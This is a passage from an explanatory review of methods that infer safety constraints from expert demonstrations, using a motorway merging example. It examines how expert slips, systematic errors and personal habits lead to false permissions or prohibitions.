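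This approach cannot rule out a constraint that forbids everything the expert did not do, because changing an unvisited cell from allowed to forbidden never breaks either of the program's conditions. Only new demonstrations can show that such a cell is allowed.

Chou and colleagues also prove that the learner can identify a particular state as forbidden only if it lies within one time step of the edge of the forbidden region. The learner can attribute a violation to one point on a path only if it already knows the rest of the path is safe, and a path cannot jump from a safe state to one deep inside the forbidden region. This limit hardly matters if the goal is to find the edge. A greater problem is that the expert's objective determines which parts of the edge the demonstrations reveal. An expert who wants the shortest route and can take a straight line has no shorter path to reject, so the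 demonstration gives no evidence of anything forbidden. The same is true of a merge when there was no shorter gap in the traffic.

When the rule limits a single known quantity, very little data can be enough. In one simulation, a robot crossed hilly ground and had to avoid slopes of 0.05 or more. The method recovered this limit exactly, on a scale divided into steps of 0.005, from one path generated by a planning program. Chou and colleagues' other experts were also simulated, except in one test where a human steered round a box and between trees in a driving simulator. Because people do not steer optimally, the researchers treated a path as certainly forbidden only if it scored at least 10% lower than the human's on the quantity the driver was assumed to minimise. The error in this test was higher than in any of their other experiments.

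Suppose the traffic data show that the motorway driver passed up openings of 0.7 and 0.9 seconds, each of which would have saved five seconds. If the driver wanted only to save time within the rule, both openings were forbidden. The driver accepted 1.4 seconds, so the limit is above 0.9 and no higher than 1.4. Everything the outward approach permits is acceptable, and everything the inward approach forbids is unacceptable, but neither approach determines whether the gaps in between are acceptable. If the true limit is 1.0 seconds, permitting them all falsely permits a gap of 0.95 seconds, while forbidding them all falsely prohibits every gap from 1.0 up to 1.4.

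### Choosing among the constraints that fit

Scobee and Sastry use the Boltzmann model to rank the constraints that fit the demonstrations. Suppose that, without any extra constraint, the model gives a journey a 40% probability of crossing a certain bridge and a 2% probability of using a certain alley, and that ten demonstrations use neither. Forbidding the bridge spreads its 40% over the other journeys, making each 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as probable. The ten demonstrations together become (1/0.6)¹⁰, or about 165, times as probable. Forbidding the alley makes them only about 1.2 times as probable, so the learner has strong evidence that the bridge is forbidden and hardly any that the alley is.

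Every constraint that spares the demonstrations raises their probability at least a little. If the learner could forbid any combination of actions, the best-scoring constraint would again forbid everything the expert did not do. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one state, action or feature at a time, always choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability, and stop when the gain becomes too small. They measure the gain by the fall in the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far the model's predictions are from the observed journeys. If a constraint removes a share *p* of the journeys that the model expected, the gain is

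−ln(1 − *p*).

This is 0.51 for the bridge and 0.02 for the alley. With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry preferred, the learner never forbids anything it predicted in fewer than about 9.5% of journeys. It would therefore miss a real ban on the alley, resulting in a false permission. In their simulation on a grid of 81 cells, the method likewise missed a ban on one diagonal move because travellers would hardly ever have made that move anyway.

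Chance can also cause false prohibitions. If a fifth of journeys normally cross a place, there is a 33% chance that none of five demonstrations will cross it, but only a 1% chance that none of 20 will. The simulation drew its travellers from the Boltzmann model with the true constraints in force. As expected, the proportion of inferred constraints that were false fell as the number of demonstrations increased.

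Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor. They first used walks across the empty floor to estimate which routes people prefer. The method then detected the obstacle, along with three squares that were not part of it. The constraint was a physical object, which is much easier to respect than a rule that requires judgement.

Kim and colleagues search for a constraint by alternating between two calculations, which they describe as a game between two players. One player finds the most rewarding behaviour that the current constraint allows. The other then looks through a class of possible constraints for the one that penalises this behaviour most, compared with the expert's. With no constraint, the best computed merge might use a gap of 0.3 seconds, which the driver never does, so the next constraint forbids gaps of about that length. The next computed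 merge might use 0.6 seconds, and the process continues. In symbols, it solves

max over *c* and λ, min over π, of *J*(π*ᴱ*, *r* − λ*c*) − *J*(π, *r* − λ*c*).

Here *J* is the total value a policy collects, π*ᴱ* is the expert's policy, π is the learner's, *r* is the known reward, *c* is the constraint and λ is its weight.

Kim and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of the constraints found leads to behaviour that gets as much reward as the expert and breaks the true constraint at most slightly more than the expert does. The proof assumes that the true constraint belongs to the class the program searches. It does not show that the learned constraint matches the true one. By their analysis, guaranteeing a match would require as many distinct optimal expert policies as there are combinations of situation and action, which is 100 in a grid with 25 cells and four moves. They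 call exact recovery "a red herring on realistic problems". That is reasonable if the program only has to act, but not if someone wants to use the learned bounds to judge other drivers.

With one task, the game also tends to produce bounds that are much too strict. Programs of this kind usually behave somewhat randomly, so they have some chance of reaching any accessible place. The constraint that best separates them from the expert therefore forbids every place the expert did not go. Kim and colleagues compared learning from one route with learning from ten, using a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The experts were programs trained with the true walls as a constraint.

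The published maps divide the maze into 100 cells, of which 64 are open. The constraint learned from one route included all the walls but also blocked 15 open cells. Ten constraints, each learned from a different route, blocked 33 open cells when combined to forbid any cell that at least one of them forbade. A single constraint trained on all ten routes matched the real maze in every cell, because it had to leave all ten experts' routes open. A learner with only one expert could get some of this benefit by watching that expert do varied tasks, such as joining traffic from different slip roads at different times of day.

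### When the shape of the boundary is unknown

The motorway rule is a single number, but a robot arm may have to avoid an irregular region whose shape nobody has described. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* uses distance to find such a region. A program generates paths that score better than the demonstrations, so each must contain something forbidden. The learner treats points on these paths as forbidden if they lie more than a set distance from every demonstrated point. It then trains a neural network to separate these points from the demonstrated ones, generates new paths under the new bounds, and repeats.

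The result depends heavily on the chosen distance. With a distance of 0.1 seconds, the learner would mark fast motorway merges with gaps below 1.3 seconds. With 0.4 seconds, it would correctly mark those below 1.0 seconds, but choosing 0.4 requires knowing how close the driver came to the limit. The paper acknowledges that the choice is tricky and notes that a distance of zero would forbid almost everything the expert did not visit.

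Its experts were simulated and had full knowledge of the true constraint. In a task where a robot arm had to avoid tall cylinders, two versions of the method learned from ten demonstrations. The forbidden regions they learned covered 94.2% and 99.9% of the true one, but only 47.6% and 42.1% of each learned region was really forbidden, so the learned regions were about 2 and 2.4 times the true size. The arm broke the true constraint in less than 0.5% of steps, so a test of safety alone would not have shown how much acceptable space the bounds excluded. The method did better at learning a robot's speed limits from 30 demonstrations, where the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions was 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.46 and 0.42 for the cylinders.

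A program can also weigh safety against reward without drawing a sharp boundary. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) seek a balance between conservative behaviour and promising behaviour that may include unsafe steps. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, gives each action a value that combines the expected reward with an assessment of how safe the situation is. This value is useful for choosing actions, but we can't tell from it alone where the admissible set ends, because it mixes reward with safety.

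Zhang and colleagues' learner first uses the expert's record to build a model of how actions change the situation. It then checks whether a slightly different action at each recorded moment would have earned more reward. If so, the constraint must have stopped the expert, and the boundary passes through that point. If not, the record gives no reason to place a boundary there.

The other evidence comes from *counterfactuals*, alternatives that the expert could have tried. The program takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration, creates 64 versions with random changes to the actions, and uses the model to predict the outcome of each. It also estimates the reward still to come after the last step, so that a version does not score well merely because its bad results come later. If a version scores higher than the expert, the program treats it as evidence of a violation. The violation is certain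 if the expert is optimal and both the model and the reward estimate are exact. When Zhang and colleagues checked the selected versions against the hidden constraints of five simulated robot tasks, between 92% and 100% contained a real violation.

Using counterfactuals alone produced a constraint that forbade everything in all five tasks, while using only the test for small improvements produced one that was too permissive in four. In a task that limited a walking robot's speed, the true constraint allowed 77% of the situations in a test set. The test for small improvements allowed 99%, and the method combining both kinds of evidence allowed 68%. The combined method came closest on average, but it still leaned towards false prohibitions, allowing less than the true constraint in every task.

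Zhang and colleagues compared their method mainly with ICSDICE, an earlier method that learns from expert demonstrations and a second set of behaviour that may break the constraint. In four simulated mazes, the average overlap with the true forbidden region was 0.71 for the new method and 0.43 for ICSDICE. On the five robot tasks, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97%. For one robot with a limit on its joint speeds, violations fell from 82 to 15 per 1,000 steps and reward rose slightly. In the speed-limited walking task, violations fell from 88 to 3, but reward fell by about a tenth.

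The new method achieved this even though it learned the constraints from only the 50,000 expert steps, while ICSDICE also had 200,000 other steps. The researchers did later use those other steps to train the robots whose violations they counted. The experts in all these experiments were simulated and obeyed the constraint.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler case, closer to the motorway, in which the learner knows the form of the rule and has to find one number. A single demonstration was enough to get close to the right number in three of four tasks. In the fourth, a robot was not allowed to go further back than position −3. Their method estimated this limit as −2.05, which wrongly prohibited almost a unit of permitted space. ICSDICE estimated it as −3.99, which wrongly permitted about a unit of prohibited space. Zhang and colleagues link their own error to demonstrations that fitted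 the conditions for optimality less well.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the learner must know | Usual error | Demonstrations in reported experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull (Lindner and colleagues) | Features on which the rules depend | False prohibition | About 200 for good driving |
| Cheaper paths (Chou and colleagues) | Objective and how actions change the situation | False permission, if whatever is not proved forbidden is allowed | 4 in the small grid, 1 for the slope limit |
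| Maximum likelihood (Scobee and Sastry) | Objective and a list of possible constraints | False prohibition with few demonstrations, false permission for unattractive actions | 100 in the grid, walks by 16 people |
| Two-player game (Kim and colleagues) | Objective and a class of constraints | False prohibition with one task | Expert data from 10 tasks in the maze |
| Positive-unlabelled learning | Objective and a suitable distance | False prohibition | 4 to 30 |
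| Counterfactuals (Zhang and colleagues) | Objective, including how small changes affect it | Mild false prohibition | 1 for a single number, about 50 for the robot tasks |

The numbers of demonstrations are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ and one robot demonstration may contain 1,000 steps. Still, the table shows the benefit of knowing the objective. The hull method works without it and gives a strong guarantee of safety, but it needs many demonstrations and produces narrow bounds. The other methods can learn from far fewer traces because they treat refusals as evidence, but they are more vulnerable to a wrong assumption about what the expert wanted.

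The experiments provide little evidence about how well the methods would work with human experts. Except in the steering test and the walks round an obstacle, the experts were all programs that obeyed the constraint by construction. Such a program also pursues exactly the objective that the researchers wrote down, so it keeps no comfortable margin unless the objective includes one. In dense traffic, a program that minimised delay under the motorway rule would accept gaps barely above 1.0 second, and even the simple range of its choices would come close to the true limit. The human driver never accepted a gap below 1.4 seconds. Good results with simulated experts therefore show that a method works when its assumptions hold, but not how often people satisfy those assumptions.

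With either kind of expert, the choice of situations can matter more than the number of traces. The algorithm in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* selects the start and goal of each new demonstration so that the expert's solution will reduce uncertainty about the constraint. On the motorway, the driver would be asked to join when the traffic offers gaps between 0.9 and 1.4 seconds. If the driver accepted a gap of 1.1 seconds, that would remove three-quarters of the false prohibitions between 1.0 and 1.4 seconds. If the driver refused it, the refusal would not show whether the rule forbids such a gap or the driver prefers more room.

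## How an expert's mistakes pass into the bounds

The fitting methods treat every recorded merge as acceptable, and most of them treat every refused opening as deliberate. Real drivers break both assumptions. Some of their mistakes are rare slips, such as misreading a mirror and pulling in 0.6 seconds ahead of another car. Others are systematic errors, such as merging at 0.8 seconds every morning in the belief that this is enough. Both kinds put short gaps in the record, but they need different remedies.

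### One slip at the edge of the range

Suppose one of the driver's 19 merges had been a mistake, with a gap of only 0.6 seconds. A learner that permits the range of recorded gaps would then wrongly permit every gap between 0.6 and 1.0 seconds. The other 18 merges can't correct this, because the lower end of the range depends only on the shortest gap.

More data makes this method less safe. If the driver has an independent 2% chance of slipping in each merge, the chance of at least one slip is 32% in 19 merges (1 − 0.98¹⁹) and 87% in 100 (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The worst slip also tends to be more severe when there are more slips. If slips are spread evenly between 0.4 and 1.0 seconds, the shortest averages 0.7 seconds with one slip and 0.5 seconds with five.

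Dropping the shortest gap before taking the range removes a single slip, but when the data are clean it makes the learner forbid more of the driver's own choices. With 19 demonstrated gaps, the driver's next gap now falls below the range if it is the shortest or second shortest of the 20, so the learner forbids 10% of the driver's choices at the lower end instead of 5%. In general, dropping the *k* shortest of *n* gaps raises this share from 1/(*n* + 1) to (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1).

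| Merges | Gaps dropped | Chance that a slip remains, at a 2% slip rate | Driver's own choices forbidden at the lower end, if the data are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 32% | 5% |
| 19 | 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 100 | 0 | 87% | 1% |
| 100 | 1 | 60% | 2% |
| 100 | 4 | 5% | 5% |

A long record is an advantage again if the learner drops more gaps as the record grows. Dropping four gaps from 100 merges gives about the same protection as dropping one from 19, and rules out about half as large a share of acceptable gaps. But the learner needs a rough slip rate to choose how many to drop, for example from the driver's own review of the merges.

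Trimming is harder when an action has several features, because no single ordering shows which record is the most extreme. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) trains a decision tree on demonstrations alone and reports that the tree naturally tolerates a limited number of bad examples, which the paper calls common in human data. This tolerance helps with occasional slips but not with an error that appears in a large share of the demonstrations.

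The convex hull of Lindner and colleagues is also vulnerable to slips. Their proof assumes that every demonstration is safe, which they name as a main limitation. The demonstrations don't have to be good, so a driver who only wastes time doesn't undermine the guarantee, but one who drives unsafely does. Because the method works with averages, it dilutes a slip. If the features record how often each gap occurs, and the most careless demonstrated policy leaves a gap of 0.6 seconds in 5% of merges, the hull permits that gap in at most 5% of merges. A program that gains from short gaps will probably leave 0.6 seconds in the full 5%.

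A mild version of this problem can occur even with a faultless expert, because the learner estimates the averages from a limited number of trips. Lindner and colleagues show that, with enough trips, behaviour inside the estimated hull exceeds the true caps by at most a small amount, with high probability. Halving that amount takes about four times as many trips. A smaller hull that allows for the estimation error would avoid the excess, but they warn that it can be overly conservative. Like trimming, it forbids more acceptable behaviour.

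### When the expert misses a better option

A learner that treats refusals as evidence makes the opposite error. Suppose an opening of 1.2 seconds passes while the driver is checking a mirror. Taking it would have saved five seconds, so the learner infers that the rule forbids it. Nothing in the record contradicts this, because the driver never accepted an opening shorter than 1.4 seconds. The learned limit is then set above 1.2 seconds, and the learner wrongly forbids every opening from 1.0 to 1.2 seconds. The limit now depends on the longest refused opening, so the earlier calculation applies again. If the driver misses 2% of acceptable openings that would have saved time, the chance of at least one miss in 100 such openings is 87%.

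Some mistakes can be detected because they contradict the expert's other choices. If the missed opening had been 1.6 seconds, no minimum gap could forbid it and still allow the driver's merge at 1.4. The learner could infer that one of the two choices was a mistake, but not which one. Similarly, a mistaken merge at 0.6 seconds would contradict the driver's refusals of 0.7 and 0.9.

A learner with a more flexible class of constraints may get no such warning, because it can forbid gaps of about 1.6 seconds while allowing shorter and longer ones. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) anticipates that, if the demonstrations are suboptimal, its own method will learn different constraints, under which those demonstrations would be optimal.

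The proof Zhang and colleagues give for their counterfactual method shows why the expert must be optimal. Suppose an alternative scores better than the expert, counting the best permitted continuation, and breaks no rule. The expert could then have followed it and finished with a higher total, which is impossible if the expert's path was the best one permitted. The alternative must therefore break a rule. But if the expert's path was only better than similar paths, or not even that, the argument fails and the alternative may be acceptable. Zhang and colleagues do not expect experts to be exactly optimal in practice.

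### Allowing for an expert who is nearly optimal

Chou and colleagues give a correction for experts who fall short of the best by a limited amount. Let *c*\* be the lowest cost that the rule allows and *c* the cost of what the expert did. Suppose the expert's cost is at most (1 + *d*) times the lowest possible:

*c* ≤ (1 + *d*)*c*\*, and therefore *c*\* ≥ *c*/(1 + *d*).

An alternative with a cost below *c*/(1 + *d*) is also below *c*\*, the lowest cost the rule allows, so it is forbidden. If the driver's merge took 12 seconds and *d* = 0.2, the best permitted merge takes at least 10 seconds. Merges under 10 seconds that meet the known physical limits are therefore forbidden, and those from 10 to 12 seconds stay undecided.

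A larger *d* leaves the learner with less evidence. With *d* = 1, it can rule out only alternatives under 6 seconds, and Chou and colleagues acknowledge that a large *d* may leave little to learn. Setting *d* too low is worse, because the proof then fails without any sign. If the best permitted merge took 8 seconds, the driver's time was 50% above the best, and a learner that assumes 20% will wrongly forbid acceptable merges that take between 8 and 10 seconds.

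Chou and colleagues also give each alternative in the middle band a probability of being unsafe. In their test with a human driver, this probability fell linearly from 1 for paths with 90% of the human's cost to 0 for paths with the same cost. For a demonstration of cost 12, the band runs from 10.8 to 12, and an alternative of cost 11.4 has a 50% chance of being unsafe. The 90% cut-off amounts to assuming, without having measured it, that the driver's cost was at most about 11% above the best.

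A fixed percentage may also be the wrong form of allowance. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, list an additive version for learning rewards, in which the expert's total reward is within a fixed amount *t* of the best. For costs, this would imply that every alternative costing less than *c* − *t* is forbidden. If drivers waste up to two seconds however long the merge takes, a 12-second merge rules out alternatives under 10 seconds, as before, but a 2-second merge rules out nothing, whereas a 20% allowance would have ruled out everything under 1.67 seconds. The learner could use merges where every gap was long to estimate which form fits, since no plausible rule explains a delay there.

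*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to learning rewards from several imperfect demonstrators. The learner keeps only the rewards under which each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance by no more than a declared amount.

One experiment used a grid of 400 cells with 20 portals that move a traveller elsewhere. Each simulated demonstrator knew about one portal and behaved as if the others did not exist. The score is the gap, under the learned reward, between the optimal behaviour and the truly best behaviour, so 0 is perfect. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, the score of a standard method that fits a noisy-choice model fell from 0.564 to 0.550, while the new method's score fell from 0.389 to 0.043. The standard method hardly improved because it tends to give high rewards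 to whatever the demonstrators did often, including their shared mistakes.

In a second test, each of five demonstrators called one of five arithmetic tools correctly and the other four incorrectly. A small language model learned from their answers how to score responses. Trained with the standard method, it scored the correct response higher than a nearly correct one 32% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. With the new method, it did so 70% of the time.

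The grid result most relevant to a learner with a single expert is 0.389. Allowing for the expert's shortcomings helped, but most of the improvement came from other demonstrators who knew about different portals. The method also needs a correct upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest tuning this limit when it is unknown.

### Noise in the actions or the record

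Small measurement errors cause trouble even when the expert makes no mistake. Suppose a driver merges exactly at the limit of 1.0 second. If the sensor reads 0.97, the driver appears to have broken the rule. If it reads 1.03, the driver appears to have had room to spare, and the learner must find another reason why the driver didn't use it. Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, point out that a common family of methods requires that the expert has respected the limits and that the learner correctly identifies which ones the expert reached. Noisy demonstrations break both conditions. Rickenbach and colleagues relax the conditions with penalty functions, which performed better than traditional relaxation methods on three simulated systems. They estimated an objective rather than a limit, so the results do not show how accurately the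 same change would recover a limit.

In *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, Papadimitriou and Li (2023) tested a method that recovers limits by finding the straight-line boundaries that bring the demonstrations as close as possible to satisfying the conditions for optimality. In a simulated navigation task with two boundaries, they added small random errors to the recorded positions. The method could misplace one of the boundaries when given one noisy demonstration, but it was more accurate with ten. They also used a simulated robot arm whose actual movements differed slightly from the simple model used to plan them, so its paths were no longer optimal. The method still recovered the boundaries well, even from one demonstration.

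These results are encouraging for random errors, which partly cancel when the learner has several demonstrations. They are weak evidence about an expert who has the wrong limit in mind, because the errors came from measurement and mechanics. The method also requires the learned boundaries to allow every demonstrated state, so a real slip could still widen them. A poor fit to the conditions for optimality may be a useful warning, though. The paths that were not optimal fitted these conditions less well than the optimal ones, and Zhang and colleagues also found a poorer fit in the task where their estimated limit was furthest out. A learner could check this fit before relying on what the expert refused.

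### When the learner has the wrong model of the driver

A probabilistic learner can avoid rejecting the true rule after a single slip by allowing for slips explicitly. Suppose it compares a minimum gap of 1.0 second with a minimum of 0.6, and sees 20 merges, one of them at 0.6 seconds. It assumes that a driver under the stricter rule slips below 1.0 second in 2% of merges, and that a driver under the looser rule would use such gaps in 30%. The ratio of the two probabilities is

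(0.02 × 0.98¹⁹) / (0.3 × 0.7¹⁹) ≈ 40,

so the record favours the stricter rule by 40 to 1. A driver who was free to use short gaps would probably have used more of them. This conclusion depends on the 30%, however. If a cautious driver would use short gaps in only 2% of merges even when the rule allowed them, the ratio is 1, and the learner can't tell a slip from a permission that the driver seldom uses.

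If six of the 20 merges had gaps below 1.0 second because the driver believes such gaps are fine, the same calculation would favour the looser rule by about 100,000 to 1. The allowance for slips does not protect the learner from a systematic error, and more merges of the same kind would make the learner more confident in the mistaken rule.

Misjudging how randomly the driver chooses can have a similar effect. In the earlier example, the driver chooses among openings A, B and C, with delays of one, two and three seconds. If all three are acceptable and β, the strength of the driver's preference for less delay, is 1, the driver passes up A about one time in three. A learner that assumes β = 3 expects this only one time in 20, so it treats each refusal as 20 to 1 evidence that A is forbidden, when the correct ratio is 3 to 1. After two refusals in a row, which happen by chance 11% of the time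 when A is acceptable, the ratio would be 400 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

The same mistake can be harmless when the learner is inferring a reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the mistake only rescales the learned reward, so the same behaviour still earns the most. But a learner that infers bounds and takes the size of the reward as given will explain the driver's extra randomness by adding prohibitions.

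### Why behaviour cannot separate an error from an intention

A systematic error is hard to remove because the learner must first identify it as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough to do this. They describe a person by a reward *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = *p*(*R*).

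For any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the behaviour. Without an assumption about the planner, behaviour therefore rules out no reward. More data from the same task would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows how the person acts in every situation it contains. Watching the person in many other tasks does not necessarily solve the problem either.

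One might hope to choose the simplest explanation. They argue that this fails too, because three very simple explanations fit any behaviour:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and succeeds.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do, and always fails.

Each of these accounts takes little more to describe than the behaviour itself. A realistic account, with goals and particular human biases, takes longer. Reversing both the goals and the way the person pursues them gives an account of about the same length that predicts the same behaviour but implies the opposite values. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first, because the length of a description depends on the language used, and the argument has to assume a reasonable one. Choosing the wrong account can have severe consequences.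 If the observer assumes nothing about how the person pursues goals, any course of action could lead to at least half the worst possible loss, under some reward that the observer can't exclude.

On the motorway, a driver who keeps merging with a 0.8-second gap may be following a rule that allows it. The driver may instead be trying to leave 1.0 second but misjudging the gap by 0.2, or may misremember a 1.0-second rule as 0.8. All three explanations can produce the same record. A learner that prefers simpler explanations would choose the first, which needs one number instead of two, but the rule on this road does not allow a 0.8-second gap.

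People distinguish other people's errors from their intentions, and often agree about which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what others want or how they go wrong that observation alone can't supply. So a learner also has to make such an assumption, and it should have a good reason for the one it makes. For slips, the learner can assume that errors are rare and independent, which is fairly mild, and the driver can help to check this by reviewing the merges. For a systematic error, the learner would need to know how the driver is mistaken, which is close to knowing the rule already.

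If nobody corrects an expert's systematic error, the best one can normally hope for is that the learner repeats it without making it worse. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves something like this for rewards. When an expert is slightly mistaken about the objective, the learned reward works about as well in a new environment as the expert would, apart from the usual estimation error. A program that follows learned bounds may do worse than the expert. If the driver goes below 1.0 second in one merge in 50, and a program that minimises delay within the learned bounds does so in one merge in five, the program makes the driver's error ten times as often.

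### What errors do to learning from demonstrations in general

Earlier results on finding one acceptable answer assumed that one of the candidate rules was exactly right. In the *agnostic* setting, which drops this assumption, the learner has to do nearly as well as the best candidate rule, even though that rule is sometimes wrong. Hanneke and colleagues find that dropping the assumption changes which problems are learnable from demonstrations, but not which are learnable from full sets of correct answers.

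Their example has one question, three possible answers and three candidate rules. One rule accepts answers 1 and 2, another accepts 1 and 3, and the third accepts 2 and 3. If one of these rules is exactly right, the problem is trivial, because the learner can repeat any answer it has seen.

Now suppose that 1 and 2 are both correct two-thirds of the time, and that only 3 is correct the rest of the time. The best rule, "1 or 2", is wrong one-third of the time. If the demonstrator picks evenly between 1 and 2 when both are correct, each of the three answers appears in a third of the demonstrations. The demonstrations would look the same if 1 or 2 were the odd one out instead of 3, so a learner can't do better than guess which answer to avoid. Averaged over the three cases, it is wrong 4/9 of the time, compared with 1/3 for the best rule, so in at least one case it does worse by 1/9 or more.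 More demonstrations would not reduce this gap. Showing the learner the full set of correct answers each time would, because it would see 1 and 2 accepted together and 3 accepted alone.

The demonstrator in this example always gives an answer that is correct on that occasion, but a third of the answers look like errors when judged by the best rule, and the learner can't tell which ones. Rules about minimum gaps avoid this difficulty if the learner only has to act. The longest available gap is acceptable under every such rule that allows a merge at all, so choosing it is wrong no more often than the best rule on the list.

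### Evidence that can expose a systematic error

A learner can find out how an expert goes wrong by watching the expert do tasks with known right answers. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) argues that methods based on behaviour alone can be very brittle when their model of the demonstrator is wrong. It recommends also collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards are known or easy to label. The learner can use this data to fit a model of how the demonstrator behaves, or to learn a direct mapping from behaviour to reward.

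Someone could ask the motorway driver to leave gaps of exactly 1.0 second on a test track and measure the results. If the gaps average 0.8 seconds, the driver misjudges them by 0.2 seconds, and the learner can treat a recorded gap of 0.8 seconds on the road as an attempt at 1.0. This assumes that the driver makes the same misjudgement in real traffic. The test also can't reveal a false belief about the rule, because a driver who judges gaps perfectly but remembers the limit as 0.8 seconds would pass. To detect that error, the learner would need evidence from outcomes, another expert or a written rule.

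Labels can also provide evidence about the bounds. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) infer constraints from demonstrations that someone has sorted into ranked groups, which can reflect different degrees of violation. They report that their method infers constraints more accurately than existing methods, and nobody has to compare every pair of demonstrations. With such labels, the slip at 0.6 seconds becomes one of the most useful merges in the record, because it is direct evidence of something forbidden. But if the driver sorts the merges and believes that 0.8 seconds is acceptable, the merges at 0.8 seconds will go into the good group.

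If several rules still fit the evidence, the learner can plan for the worst of them. Lazzati and Metelli propose this for rewards. For each decision, the learner finds the largest loss it could cause under any reward that fits the evidence, then picks the decision for which that loss is smallest.

Suppose the remaining limits are 0.8 and 1.0 second, and the learner must decide whether to permit a gap of 0.9. Suppose also that permitting it causes no loss if the limit is 0.8, but a loss of 100 from harm if the limit is 1.0. Forbidding it causes a loss of 5 from delay if the limit is 0.8, and no loss if the limit is 1.0. The worst-case loss is 100 for permitting and 5 for forbidding, so the learner forbids the gap. Lazzati and Metelli use the smaller worst-case loss, here 5, to measure how uninformative the evidence is for the decision. If it is too high, they recommend collecting more evidence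 or accepting a weaker guarantee.

This protects the learner only if the true rule is still among those it considers. If the learner has accepted the driver's merges at 0.8 seconds as certainly correct, it has ruled out a limit of 1.0 second and will permit the gap of 0.9 seconds.

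## Telling the expert's habits and limits from the shared rule

An expert who never makes a mistake can still lead the learner to the wrong bounds. Suppose the motorway driver knows that the rule allows gaps down to 1.0 second, but finds gaps under 1.4 seconds uncomfortable and never uses them. All 19 merges obey the rule, yet bounds based on them wrongly prohibit gaps from 1.0 up to 1.4 seconds. The driver's margin is an *idiosyncrasy*, a regular feature of one expert's behaviour that is acceptable but not required by the shared rule. A reviewer therefore has no reason to object to it, unlike a systematic error.

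More merges by the same driver will not correct these bounds. Let *r* be the limit that the rule sets and *h* the driver's own limit, whatever its origin. The shortest gap the driver will ever leave is

max(*r*, *h*) = max(1.0, 1.4) = 1.4.

To get closer to *r*, the learner needs records with a lower *h*. How to obtain them depends on whether the driver's limit comes from taste, the car or the controls.

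### Taste

An expert will override some preferences when the benefit is large enough. Suppose the driver prefers gaps of at least 1.4 seconds and considers each tenth of a second below that as bad as five seconds of waiting. A 1.2-second gap is then worth taking only if it saves more than 10 seconds. The driver refuses it on an ordinary morning, when it would save five seconds, but takes it in heavy traffic, when the next opening is 30 seconds away. That one merge shows that a 1.2-second gap is acceptable.

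This is why varied tasks help. Chou and colleagues look for constraints that hold whatever the task, such as an accident scene that a car must avoid wherever it is going. In the maze experiment by Kim and colleagues, the false walls learned from a single route would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Kim and colleagues also prove that a learner that sees enough tasks can do well on new ones from the same source. The number of tasks needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many.

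But a driver may also have a fixed personal minimum and refuse a gap of 1.2 seconds however long the wait. Like the rule, that minimum holds across all of the driver's tasks, so varied tasks cannot separate the two, and the learner needs demonstrations from a second person. The maze experiment did not test this case because its experts had no such habits.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues designed their 2026 method, multi-objective constraint inference, for records that mix several people's behaviour without naming them. It assumes that there are a few types of expert, each with its own preferences, and that all types obey the same prohibitions. The method repeats three steps:

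- It estimates how likely each type is to have produced each route. If the types are equally common and a route is nine times as probable under one type's preferences as under the other's, the route counts 90% towards the first type and 10% towards the other.
- It adjusts each type's preferences to fit the routes assigned to it.
- It adds prohibitions one at a time, as Scobee and Sastry's method does, but judges each candidate by how well it explains all the types' routes together.

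The researchers tested this on a grid of 36 cells containing grass, rocks, water and ordinary ground. Ten simulated routes came from an expert who liked grass and ten from an expert who liked rocks, and neither could enter water. The method correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several harmless cells that neither expert had visited, including a cell of ordinary ground near the top right corner.

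On a 25-cell grid, the inferred constraint had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume all experts have the same aims. If each cell is marked either allowed or forbidden, these errors correspond to less than one wrong cell on average, versus about six and nine for the earlier methods.

Separating the two sets of preferences seems to explain little of this improvement. In 50 further data sets, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues compared their usual method with a version that fitted a single set of preferences to everyone. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of inferred prohibitions that are real with the share of real prohibitions found. The score was 0.907 with two sets of preferences and 0.891 with one, a difference much smaller than the variation between data sets. The mean squared error with one set was 0.0267,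 still far below that of the earlier methods.

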